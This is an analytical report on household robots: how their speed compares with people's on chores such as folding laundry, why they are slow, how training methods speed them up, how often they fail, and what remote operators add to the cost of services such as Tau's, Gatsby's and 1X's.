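A person might tidy a bedroom in ten minutes and make a bed in three. If a robot looks about as fast as a person when its footage is played at ten times normal speed, its speed ratio is 0.1, and it would take half an hour to make the bed. That ratio is only a guess at the slow end. Gatsby's robot spent three hours in its first paying customer's apartment, but nobody timed a person cleaning the same rooms, so we can't calculate a speed ratio from that visit.

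The table collects the timings. All the human times in minutes or seconds are estimates.

| Chore | Robot | Source and date | Control and setting | Robot's time | Person's time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a garment | Memo | Humanoid.Guide, July 2026 | Autonomous; new homes | 2 min 13 s | 20 s | 0.15 |
| Fold a shirt | DYNA's robot | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 | Autonomous; setting not given | 90 s | 20 s | 0.22 |
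| Fold a sweater | NEO | DroneXL, October 2025 | Teleoperated; setting not given | 2 min | 20 s | 0.17 |
| Fold a towel | CLOiD | Tom's Guide and Mastercard, January 2026 | Control not given; trade show | 30–60 s | 10 s | 0.17–0.33 |
| Fold 15 garments | Memo | Calculated from the July 2026 median | Autonomous; new homes | 33 min | 5 min | 0.15 |
| Load three dishes | NEO | DroneXL, October 2025 | Teleoperated; setting not given | 5 min | 30 s | 0.1 |
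| Load and unload a dishwasher | Figure's humanoid | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 | Autonomous; no new kitchen shown | Ratio only | Ratio only | About 0.6 |
| Clear a table into a dishwasher | Memo | eWeek, undated | Autonomous; setting not given | 12 min or more (estimate) | 3 min | 0.25 or less |
| Tidy a bedroom | Physical Intelligence's robot | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 | Autonomous; some new homes | Not given | 10 min | Unknown |
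| Make a bed | Physical Intelligence's robot | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 | Autonomous; some new homes | Not given | 3 min | Unknown |

### How a genuine video can mislead

Sped-up video is the easiest distortion to correct, as long as the company states the playback speed and keeps it constant. SkildAI varied the speed within one clip of a robot putting earphones in their case, so Rivière and Denain could say only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person. They found it easier to judge an hour of uncut footage of Figure's humanoid sorting packages, in which the robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

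Companies also choose which attempt to publish. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, complained that outsiders usually don't know how many tries a robot needed or what the test conditions were, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). The complaint is fair, though Zhao has a product to promote. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts at the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult household tasks. At that rate, if each attempt took five minutes and the robot started again after every failure, a video of one successful attempt would last five minutes, but finishing the task would take nearly ten on average.

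A robot's speed in a demonstration may also depend on the room. *LG's CLOiD robot can fold laundry and serve food… very slowly* describes LG's 15-minute show, in which CLOiD fetched milk and put a croissant in an oven, as "very carefully choreographed". Training can also unintentionally make a robot dependent on one setting. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a robot test explains that a person typically guides the robot through a task hundreds of times to produce the training data. If all of those runs used the same table and dishes, a video filmed there is weak evidence of how fast the robot would work in someone else's kitchen. Rivière and Denain noticed a likely example of this dependence, in which Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole.

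Promotional videos sometimes show a different version of a robot from the one exhibited. SwitchBot, which makes robot vacuums, showed its Onero H1 at CES with claw-like hands, but in its promotional video the robot washed windows and put away dishes with five-fingered hands. SwitchBot said it would sell both versions, according to Engadget's *Switchbot came to CES with a laundry robot*.

The hardest distortion to spot comes from when timing starts and stops. Sunday's time of 2 minutes 13 seconds is a proper measurement of folding, but it leaves out everything before the clothes are dry and after they are folded.

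### One load, from hamper to drawer

Going by 周's figures, the average job in Memo's autumn trial was close to 15 garments. A person might spend about 15 minutes on a load that size, including about 5 minutes of folding but not the time the washer and dryer run.

No robot has a published time for every step, so the robot column combines several machines. The folding time is Memo's median. The time for loading the washer comes from the Onero H1, which took nearly two minutes at CES to pick one garment off a couch, carry it a few feet and put it in the machine. The remaining steps use Rivière and Denain's general range for robots, which is three to ten times slower than a person.

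| Step | Person (estimate) | Robot | Basis for the robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the hamper and sort the clothes | 3 min | 9–30 min | 3–10 times slower |
| Load the washer and start it | 1 min | 30 min | Onero H1, one garment at a time |
| Move the clothes to the dryer | 1 min | 3–10 min | 3–10 times slower |
| Empty the dryer and carry the clothes | 1 min | 3–10 min | 3–10 times slower |
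| Fold 15 garments | 5 min | 33 min | Memo's median |
| Put them away | 4 min | 12–40 min | 3–10 times slower |
| Total | 15 min | 90–153 min | |

The robot takes between an hour and a half and just over two and a half hours to do the whole load, three to five times as long as the folding alone. It does the full job at 0.1 to 0.17 times a person's speed, so the figure of 0.15 for folding is a reasonable guide to its relative speed on the whole load.

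Loading the washer accounts for much of the difference. The Onero made a separate trip for each garment, whereas a person picks up an armful. Engadget's reporter couldn't tell whether the robot was really that slow or whether the show's poor Wi-Fi and the wish to hold a crowd had slowed it down. If a robot could load by the armful and was otherwise three to ten times slower than a person, loading would drop to 3 to 10 minutes and the total to 63 to 133 minutes.

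The table also favours the robot by assuming that it never drops a sock behind the dryer and can open every drawer. The 33 minutes for folding is probably a little low, because the median doesn't reflect the occasional garment that takes very long to fold, and Sunday counted only successful folds. A load with several pairs of jeans would take longer.

The washer and dryer take another hour and three-quarters, so a robot that started a load at 9 a.m. would finish putting it away between about 12:15 and 1:20 p.m. A family that owned a robot and washed three loads a week would need four and a half to eight hours of its time, which fits easily into the hours most people are out. At Tau's rate of $30 an hour, each load would cost $45 to $77 in robot time. The customer would also have to run the washer and dryer between visits or pay for the time the robot spends waiting.

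## Why are they slow, and how quickly are they getting faster?

Household robots are slow mainly because they learn by copying human operators, who move them slowly, and because they often miss a grasp and have to try again. Better training partly fixes both problems, and in published tests it has made robots roughly 1.2 to 3 times faster at particular tasks. There are too few repeated timings of the same chore to estimate how much faster robots get each year.

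### Robots copy slow teachers

Most of these robots learn a chore by imitating recordings of a human operator, and they copy the operator's pace as well as the movements. Operators are slow partly because they have no good standard way to feel the forces on the robot's hands, a limitation the roboticist Benjie Holson points out in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). Novices also often hesitate or pause where experienced operators don't, according to *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

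*Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured how much of a robot's available speed human operators use. In simulated tasks, they used only a third to two-thirds of the movement the controller allowed in each time step. They moved about as slowly far from the object, where there was little to get wrong, as they did close to it.

Developers can make a robot faster by speeding up the recordings and retraining it on them. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) reports robots that work up to 3 times faster, and *SAIL* (2025) reports speedups of up to 3.2 times on real machines. But a robot fails more often if the recordings are sped up too much. When Li and colleagues trained a simulated arm to move a can, it succeeded 92% of the time with recordings at the original speed, 87% at 1.5 times that speed, 60% at double speed and 1% at triple speed.

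They trace the collapse to a limit in the simulated controller, which can move the gripper at most 5 centimetres in each step of a twentieth of a second. Suppose the operator moved it 3 centimetres in each of two steps, and the sped-up recording merges them into one step of 6 centimetres. The arm covers only 5, so it ends up a centimetre short of its position in the training data, and the next movement starts from the wrong place.

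Li and colleagues therefore merged steps only when the total stayed within the limit. This made the recordings 1.25 to 1.89 times as fast, depending on the task. With the most cautious setting, the can-moving robot succeeded 96% of the time and finished in 4.6 seconds instead of 5.5. If the hypothetical home robot's training recordings could be sped up as much, its speed ratio would rise from 0.25 to between 0.31 and 0.47.

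Moon and colleagues got a similar gain on a real arm. They trained a model on people moving a handheld gripper, which is quicker than remote control, and used it to reset the timing of the robot's demonstrations. The arm then stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Training on only the fastest quarter of the demonstrations worked badly, with 9 successes in 30 trials.

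*EgoSpeedUp* (2026) uses videos of people to work out how fast a robot should move. *SpeedTuning* (2026) trains a second model to set how fast an existing one runs. This requires no new demonstrations.

### Pauses between movements

A vision-language-action model plans a short burst of movement at a time. The model in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) produces 50 commands covering one second. The robot might carry out the first 20, which takes 0.4 seconds, before the model processes new camera images and plans again. If each plan took 0.1 seconds and the robot paused while it waited, it would be still for a fifth of the time.

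The remedy is to compute the next burst while the current one runs. Physical Intelligence published a method for this in June 2025, according to the company's website, and SAIL also schedules movements around computing delays. But the arm keeps moving during the computation, so the new plan starts from a position the arm has already left. Moon and colleagues' controller drops the outdated steps and moves the arm onto the rest of the plan without a jump in position, velocity or acceleration.

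Their controller raised the success rate for folding a towel from 13% to 97%, using a model trained at the original pace. The controller also keeps the arm within its speed and force limits, so removing pauses doesn't account for all of the improvement. In the example with the 0.1-second wait, removing the pauses would make the robot at most 1.25 times as fast.

### Missed grasps

Cloth is hard to plan for because a towel can bunch up in countless ways, whereas a wooden block, as Holson notes, can rest on only one of six sides. A robot that picks up the wrong fold has to put it down, look again and take another grip. Rigid objects can be hard to handle too. Before extra training, the robot in *RL Token* would approach a socket with a plug, back off slightly, adjust and try again, sometimes several times.

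Learning by imitation makes these errors worse, because a small mistake leaves the robot in a situation its teachers seldom showed it, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, and so on until the attempt fails or runs out of time. Most failures in Physical Intelligence's box-folding tests came from running out of time.

More practice data from the actual job helps. Weave, the maker of the Isaac robots, folds customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundromat using Physical Intelligence's software. Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026) reports that adding Weave's own data to the early training cut runs of two or more missed grasps per load by 42%. The time saved may be small. If a half-hour load had 20 such runs lasting 15 seconds each, avoiding 42% of them would save about two minutes.

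### Practice instead of imitation: π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, from November 2025, is the best-documented attempt to make robots faster at chores by letting them practise. Its training method, called Recap, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. It has four steps:

1. Researchers train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many time steps remain before the task succeeds.
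2. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one chore.
3. The robot attempts the chore hundreds of times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may take over to correct serious mistakes.
4. The researchers update the value function with the new attempts and use it to label each action. Actions that did enough to bring success closer get the label "positive" and the others "negative". The model trains on both, and afterwards the robot runs with the label set to "positive".

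The researchers can repeat the last two steps. The robot gets faster because it loses a point for every time step and many for failing, so a quick success scores better than a slow one. The operator's corrections mainly fix large errors. According to *π∗0.6*, they can't be relied on to improve overall speed, so that improvement has to come from the robot's own attempts.

The robot had 200 seconds for the T-shirt test, 500 seconds to fold and stack a button-up shirt, 200 seconds to make a double espresso and 600 seconds to build, label and stack a cardboard box. These limits are generous. If a person takes 40 seconds to fold a button-up shirt, a robot could pass with a speed ratio of 0.08.

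After learning from demonstrations, the model practised, and its throughput (successful completions per hour) more than doubled for the button-up shirt and the espresso. On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of practice, each with 300 attempts spread across four robots and no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, so the second mostly made the robot faster. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled after the second. Each of these rounds took 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an operator's help.

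A robot can double its throughput by working faster or by failing less, and Physical Intelligence's two accounts of the espresso test suggest different mixes of the two. According to the paper, failures fell by about half, to less than 10%. If the success rate rose from 80% to 90%, attempts must also have become about 1.8 times faster for throughput to double. But according to the company's announcement of π∗0.6, the espresso success rate more than doubled, in which case the robot need not have moved any faster. The doubling is good evidence of higher throughput, but entering it in the cost formula as a doubled speed ratio and then raising the success rate as well would count the gain in reliability twice.

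The finished robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. It apparently folded 50 items in that time, which is at least 2.4 minutes each, so even after practice it was still several times slower than a person.

### What came next

In 2026, Physical Intelligence worked on reducing the practice robots need and making the results more general. Xu and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the movements it proposed. They tested this on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. With 15 minutes to five hours of robot data per task, the robots did the hardest part of the work up to three times faster.

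The Ethernet result is the most encouraging, because half of the robot's attempts at the insertion were faster than any of the operators' demonstrations. The robot had learned to press on the connector and wiggle it slightly, which it would not have learned through imitation alone because nobody had shown it.

However, the threefold gain applies to a short part of each task. The hardest phases typically lasted 5 to 20 seconds in tasks of 30 to 120 seconds. If a one-minute task has a 15-second hard phase and that phase becomes three times faster, the whole task takes 50 seconds, a speedup of only 1.2 times.

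Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a single model that did the laundry, espresso and box tasks about as well as the separate π∗0.6 models trained for each, and sometimes with higher throughput. Its training data included labels for speed and quality, so a user can ask for fast work in the prompt. The model also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, despite having no laundry data from those arms, and succeeded as often as experienced operators using them for the first time. One model that does several jobs quickly would be very useful in a household, even if no single job gets much faster.

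Rival labs have published less about speed. Figure's Helix 02 carried out 61 actions in a four-minute autonomous task, according to the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026). That is about one action every four seconds, including walking, but it can't be compared with human speed without a person's time for the same sequence. Figure's robots also get less done because they still often fail in unfamiliar homes, even with the newer Helix 2.5.

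### What software can't speed up

Leg motors, at least, are powerful enough for housework at a human pace. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in Beijing in August 2026. But a robot built for sprinting has little in common with one that folds shirts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in Scientific American that when people see a robot do one thing impressively, they wrongly assume it has a person's general competence.

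Arms and hands have tighter limits. Li and colleagues found that a simulated arm does worse when the moment the gripper closes is sped up in its training data. On one precise assembly task, this lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points. They also sped up 429 movements of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid while keeping every joint within its speed limit. At 2.3 times the original pace, the robot completed 71% of them. Faster motors and grippers would raise these limits, but the owner would have to pay for them.

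Once software has sped up the recordings to nearly the limit of the robot's permitted movement, speeding them up again does almost nothing. When Li and colleagues tried their method on demonstrations made by a machine that already used 95% of the permitted movement, the demonstrations barely changed.

Safety limits a robot's speed further when people are nearby. An arm that moves twice as fast hits with four times the energy, and a robot carrying a hot pan needs more time to stop. Legs add another risk, because a robot that starts to fall must throw a foot forward very quickly to catch itself. Holson told Scientific American that this makes legged robots dangerous, and that it is much easier to make a safe robot with a wheeled base, arms and a head. A wheeled robot could plausibly work faster in an empty house and slow down when someone comes home, though it would still have to handle fragile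 things like wine glasses gently.

Batteries affect how long a robot can work each day more than how fast it does any chore. At a humanoid event in Greece in 2025, robots occasionally froze for a battery change, according to Gulf Today's *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025). This should matter less at home, because a load of laundry fits within one NEO charge and the robot can recharge while the washer and dryer run. If a full charge took two hours, a robot in a house left empty for eight hours could still work for six, twice as long as the hypothetical robot needs.

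### The Humanoid Olympic Games

Holson was disappointed that the World Humanoid Robot Games featured kickboxing instead of housework, so in September 2025 he set 15 challenges of his own, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs). The tasks ranged from wiping a counter with a wet sponge to peeling an orange by hand. Entrants had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken to do the same task.

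By 22 December, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15. Holson's timetable, as he gave it to Scientific American, was a month or two for some bronze tasks, the following six months for silver and gold ones, and a year to 18 months for the hardest. The magazine says he had expected the challenges to take years, but this timetable is shorter for most of them. The main exception was hanging up a dress shirt, which he had put at 3 to 10 years away. Physical Intelligence didn't solve that one because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

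Holson was more surprised that the robot succeeded with simple equipment. He had picked tasks that he thought would need a sense of touch or many-fingered hands, but Physical Intelligence did them with cameras and two-fingered grippers. Most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). A model without general training on robot data failed every task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model.

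A pass shows that a robot can do a task, but it is weak evidence of how much work the robot can do in an hour. The rules require a speed ratio of only 0.1, and the company's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts. A robot that barely met the time limit and succeeded that often would do about three minutes of human-equivalent work per hour (0.1 × 0.52 = 0.052 hours). The actual robots may have been much faster than the limit. IHMC Robotics, which won the first door medal in October 2025, took 18 seconds to get through a door with a round knob. If a person needs three seconds, that is a speed ratio of 0.17.

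Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned its model on data collected for each task, so the model may not pass in other rooms. Holson said that each step towards a robot that works anywhere seems to take about ten times as much data. But he cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

### Is there a yearly rate?

The best way to measure progress would be to time the same chore every year, in the same homes and by the same rules. The nearest things to that are a few pairs of results:

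| Task | Earlier result | Later result | Gain | Main difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cups | SAIL, June 2025: 14.71 s, 40% success | Moon and colleagues, October 2026: 3.50 s, 97% success | 4.2 times faster | Different models and training data |
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | π∗0.6, November 2025, before practice | Same study, after two rounds | 1.5 times the throughput | None, but the gain is from one training effort |
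| Laundry, espresso and boxes | π∗0.6, November 2025 | π0.7, April 2026 | About the same throughput, sometimes higher | One general model replaced several specialists |
| Fold mixed clothes in a new home | π∗0.6, November 2025: at least 2.4 min per item | Memo, July 2026: median of 2 min 13 s | At least 1.1 times faster | Different robots and clothes |
| Peel an orange | Physical Intelligence: 2 min 46 s | Star Motion Era: 1 min 47 s | 1.6 times faster | Different robots; test dates not given |

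The orange times come from BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, a secondary source that favours the winner, so they deserve little weight.

Robots have sped up fastest at stacking cups, by the equivalent of about threefold a year. But Moon and colleagues' robot already stacked cups in 6.02 seconds before they changed the timing of its demonstrations. More than half of the improvement over SAIL therefore came from starting with a different system, and the new method contributed only a factor of 1.72. Stacking cups is also much easier than housework because cups are rigid.

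The comparison between π∗0.6 and π0.7 is more useful to a buyer because the same company measured the same jobs. Throughput changed little over five months. Together, these comparisons are consistent with anything from almost no yearly gain to a tripling, a range too wide to extrapolate from.

They fit better with occasional jumps of 1.5 to 2 times, when someone retrains a robot for a particular chore. These jumps may not repeat, because a robot can stop copying its operator's hesitation only once, and a success rate of 90% has little room to rise. Further gains would have to come from better hardware or better techniques, like the wiggle the robot discovered with the Ethernet plug.

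Speeding up one skill also speeds up the whole chore by a smaller factor. If Memo folded twice as fast, a full load of laundry would take 74 to 137 minutes of robot time instead of 90 to 153, which is only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Loading the washer by the armful would save more time.

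## How often do they need human help, and what does that help cost?

Sunday's Memo, the home robot with the best-documented record, fails on about one garment in 112 when folding laundry. Cleaning an apartment is much harder, and each humanoid that Tau sends to clean one still has its own operator. If the operator is paid $20 an hour and the robot works at half a person's speed, the operator adds $40 to the cost of the work a person would do in an hour. At a quarter of a person's speed, the operator adds $80.

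An intervention is any moment when a person has to take over, correct or restart a robot that is working by itself. Each one takes either a paid operator's time or the owner's.

### Folding laundry at 99%

Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) to fold a garment in homes that were new to it, using the same version of the ACT-2 model throughout. An attempt counted as a success if Memo folded the garment and added it to the stack without help, even if it retried along the way. One annotator graded each attempt and a second reviewed the grade, using rules that Sunday had set beforehand.

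Sunday doesn't say how many homes it used. Attempts in only five homes would be much weaker evidence of how Memo would do in another home than the same number spread over fifty. Memo folded all 98 pairs of shorts successfully, but only 96% of leggings and 95% of blouses, though the blouse figure reflects a single failure in 19. Sunday left out underwear as well as socks, so a person still has to deal with a good part of an ordinary family's wash.

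The average fold took 2 minutes 19 seconds, a rate of about 26 garments an hour. That is slower than SpeedFolding, a 2022 system from researchers in Berkeley and Karlsruhe, which folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with 93% success, according to Michigan Public (2022). The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the big improvement since then seems to be in reliability, since SpeedFolding failed about eight times as often as Memo.

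Some of Memo's successful folds were a little untidy. Annotators started each fold at five stars and took one off for each kind of flaw, such as a sleeve sticking out by more than two inches. Thirteen folds had two kinds of flaw. If a family would redo those, and they are counted as failures, the success rate falls to 97.5%.

### How small errors add up

Small failure rates add up over a whole load. If a robot succeeds with each garment 99% of the time, its chance of handling 30 garments without a failure is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The table also shows the number of failures per year for a family that washes three loads of 15 garments a week.

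| Success per garment | Chance of 30 garments without a fault | Failed garments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 11% | 164 |
| 97.5% | 47% | 59 |
| 99% | 74% | 23 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 2 |

The middle column assumes that failures are independent. In practice they may cluster, for example because one bedroom is too dark. More loads would then be finished without any failures, and the remaining loads would have more failures each.

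A 99% success rate is good enough for laundry. A person can refold a shirt in about 20 seconds, so fixing 23 failures a year would take the family about eight minutes. The same failure rate would be much more annoying with dishes. In *TRI Taking on the Hard Problems in Manipulation* (2019), Toyota Research Institute asks whether people would accept a robot that broke a dish once a week. If a household uses 30 dishes a day, that robot handles more than 99.5% of them safely. Better dexterity wouldn't prevent the institute's other example, in which a robot fails to recognise a mug painted by a child and throws it away.

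### The 12% figure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives a much lower success rate for housework. The rate comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities in simulated homes. Its designers chose the activities by asking people what they wanted robots to do. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, the best team's software fully completed 12.4% of the test tasks. With partial credit for the goals it met, it scored about 26%.

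These results are compatible with Memo's 99%, because folding a shirt is one short skill, while a BEHAVIOR task combines many skills and requires the robot to move around a house. A robot that succeeds at each step 81% of the time finishes a ten-step task in about 12% of attempts. To finish nine in ten, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time. Robots succeed much more often at short simulated tasks. On RLBench, a benchmark of 18 brief jobs such as stacking objects, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89% in 2025.

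The AI Index gives no BEHAVIOR score later than 2025, so the 12% predates ACT-2 and the other models of 2026. It also comes from a simulator, which only approximates cloth, friction and lighting. Figure's humanoid achieved 56% in 30 unfamiliar real homes in September. That is a better guide to general housework now, although Figure chose a different and probably easier set of tasks.

### Robots that clean apartments

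Tau's cleaning service shows robots working outside a company's own tests. By November, its price had gone from $30 for an hour with one robot to $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a one-off visit, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). If these visits also last an hour, one-off customers pay $50 per robot hour and weekly customers still pay $30, which fits the price Maxam reported in December.

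MIT Technology Review's reporter signed up without at first saying they were a journalist, which makes the account more useful than a press demonstration. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment. Tau didn't charge for the visit. The second visit went better, though the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

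Sunday's numbers don't include stalls like these. A robot that depends on a remote operator can stall because of its software, its motors, the home's internet connection or the operator's overheated headset several miles away.

MarketWatch's Christine Ji had a smoother visit and ended up with a clean apartment. But Ji had tidied beforehand, putting away mail and taping paper over photographs to hide personal information from the cameras (*Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?*, 2026). If that took 20 minutes, and two robots each working at a quarter of human speed cleaned for an hour, Ji did 20 minutes of work to avoid 30 minutes of cleaning.

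Tau's software can do some of the work. In July, its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told ABC News that vacuuming was "working pretty well already" and that wiping a counter was doable (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). In August, he told CBS News that mostly humans decided where the robot should vacuum. By November, Weinzierl said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. The software may have improved, or an operator may still choose the area before the robot cleans it. For beds and laundry, the robot copies an operator's movements.

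*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino's Reuters report on Tau, describes the home as a cluttered, unpredictable place where automation has struggled before. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by early November, about 14 a week. Koch plans to reach 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027. According to KTVU, Tau keeps a record of every visit for seven years, including how long the work took and what went wrong. If Tau added the operator's minutes to these records and published the averages, customers could see how much of the cleaning the software does.

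Gatsby says its robot cleaned its first customer's apartment in May with no operator, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). The company's founder, Frishberg (2026), writes that it picked the customer at random from its waiting list, which makes it less likely that the apartment was specially prepared. Gatsby hasn't fully answered the question Geekspin raises about what a remote operator can see during a visit. Gatsby charges a flat $150, which is at the bottom of the $150 to $300 range that Frishberg gives as the usual price of a human cleaning service in San Francisco.

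In China, the robotics company X Square and the home-services platform 58.com send a robot along with a human cleaner. A three-hour visit costs 149 yuan ($22), and an X Square engineer helps the robot into the apartment, according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026). One cleaner told AFP that the robot had reduced the workload "a bit", but two people are present for each robot, so it isn't saving labour costs yet.

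| Service | Price | Robot hours | Price per robot hour | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau, at launch (July 2026) | $30 | 1 | $30 | One operator, plus delivery staff |
| Tau, weekly (November 2026) | $60 | 2, if the visit lasts an hour | $30 | Two operators, plus delivery staff |
| Tau, one-off (November 2026) | $100 | 2, if the visit lasts an hour | $50 | Two operators, plus delivery staff |
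| Gatsby (May 2026) | $150 | About 3 | $50 | Delivery staff; Gatsby reports no operator |
| X Square and 58.com (June 2026) | $22 | Up to 3 | $7 | A cleaner and an engineer |

### What an operator adds to the bill

Help adds w·m/(s·q) to the cost formula for each human-equivalent hour. Suppose the operator earns $20 an hour and rescues every failed attempt, so all the work is acceptable and q is 1. With one operator per robot and a speed ratio of 0.5, the robot needs two hours to do the housework a person does in one, and the operator costs $40.

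| Operators | $20 an hour, speed ratio 0.5 | $20 an hour, speed ratio 0.25 | $5 an hour, speed ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot | $40 | $80 | $10 |
| One per five robots | $8 | $16 | $2 |
| One per twenty robots | $2 | $4 | $0.50 |

The middle column is closer to what robots can do now, since most of the timings for household chores give speed ratios between 0.1 and 0.25. At a speed ratio of 0.5, going from one robot per operator to five saves $32 per human-equivalent hour, and going from five to twenty saves only another $6. A company can therefore cut most of the cost of operators' wages without near-perfect autonomy, as long as an operator can safely leave each robot alone for most of the hour.

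Remote operators already take over Isaac 0, the stationary laundry folder, for 5 to 10 seconds at a time, and a load takes 30 to 90 minutes, according to RoboHorizon's *This $8,000 Robot Folds Your Laundry... With a Little Human Help* (2026). The robot folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs help with harder items such as trousers and pillowcases, according to Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* (2026).

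Suppose a one-hour load has 30 items and each needs a 10-second correction. The corrections take five minutes in total, so one operator could in theory look after twelve robots. But the operator also has to look through the cameras and work out what has gone wrong. If that takes 30 seconds each time, the load takes 20 minutes of the operator's time, and one person can look after only three robots. Cutting the number of interventions may therefore save more than making each one shorter.

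Xue (2025), in *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)*, expects one person to supervise three to five robots. In Xue's example, a robot loads most of a dishwasher but can't fit the biggest pot in. A supervisor takes over to load it, then goes back to watching the whole group.

If one operator helps five robots, and each needs six minutes of help an hour at random times, two or more will need it at once about 8% of the time. This is tolerable because a robot holding a towel can wait. Twenty such robots would need two hours of help every hour, which is more than one operator can give. For one operator to handle twenty, each robot could need only about a minute of help an hour.

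Memo would easily meet that standard if it only folded laundry. At 26 garments an hour and a 0.9% failure rate, it fails about once every four hours. Even if each rescue took three minutes, twenty Memos would keep an operator busy for about a quarter of the time. A robot that also cleaned the kitchen would need far more help, and staffing would have to cover the chore that needs the most help.

Safety is a harder limit on the ratio. Tau's operators watch for people who get too close and can make the robot lie down on the floor, according to CBS News. One person can't do this reliably for twenty video feeds, so each robot would have to notice danger and stop by itself. ResponsibleRobotBench tests this ability by presenting models with electrical, fire and chemical hazards and requiring them to ask for human help when they need it, according to Stanford HAI. The best model, GPT-4o, completed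 64% of the tasks safely. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would very likely do better, but a robot in a family's kitchen needs a rate far closer to 100%.

m also has to include operators' idle time. Many owners will want the robot to work on weekday mornings, when they are out, and few will want it to work at 3 a.m. If an operator is busy for only half of a shift, each hour of help costs $40 in wages instead of $20.

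### 1X's remote experts

When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, the robot needed a remote expert for chores such as cleaning a bathroom and vacuuming, according to Fortune (2025). During a visit described in The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*, NEO walked through the dining room and kitchen by itself, while a technician with a headset and two joysticks guided its hands.

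1X can afford only limited help from human operators. At $20 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription would pay for 25 hours of an operator's time, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. An hour of help each week is far more realistic and would cost about $87 a month, or 17% of the fee. At a speed ratio of 0.25, though, the robot would do only as much housework in that hour as a person does in 15 minutes.

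For a customer who pays $20,000 outright, the same weekly hour would cost about $1,040 a year, or $4,160 over four years. If 1X includes the help in the price, it will have to pay those wages after each sale. If it later charges for the help, the robot will cost owners about a fifth more than they expected. The amount will depend on how quickly NEO learns. 1X plans to teach it using the assisted sessions, all of which become training data for the company's Redwood model, according to Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*.

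### Why the fees need not cover the costs

Tau's prices look too low to cover its costs. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News. If a robot lasts four years and cleans for 1,000 hours a year, that is $12.50 an hour. The operator's wage adds $20, which is optimistic for San Francisco. Tau's staff also have to deliver and collect the robots. If this takes one person an hour per visit, it adds $10 for each of two robots. Weekly customers pay $30, but these costs total $42.50 per robot hour, before repairs, insurance, the van and support staff.

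The actual loss is probably larger, because even a small fleet that made a couple of hundred one-hour visits in 14 weeks would fall far short of 1,000 paid hours per robot a year.

Tau says in its policy that recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", according to The Gadgeteer. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists film the whole visit, and Tau also stores depth data and every movement the operator makes. Training a model by imitation requires this combination of data.

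Without customers, Tau would have to gather the same kind of data in rooms of its own. On the assumptions above, each hour would cost $32.50 for the robot and operator, plus rent. An hour in a customer's home costs $42.50, but the customer pays $30, so Tau's net cost is $12.50. Tau also gets data from a different kitchen in each home, a variety it couldn't easily reproduce in its own rooms.

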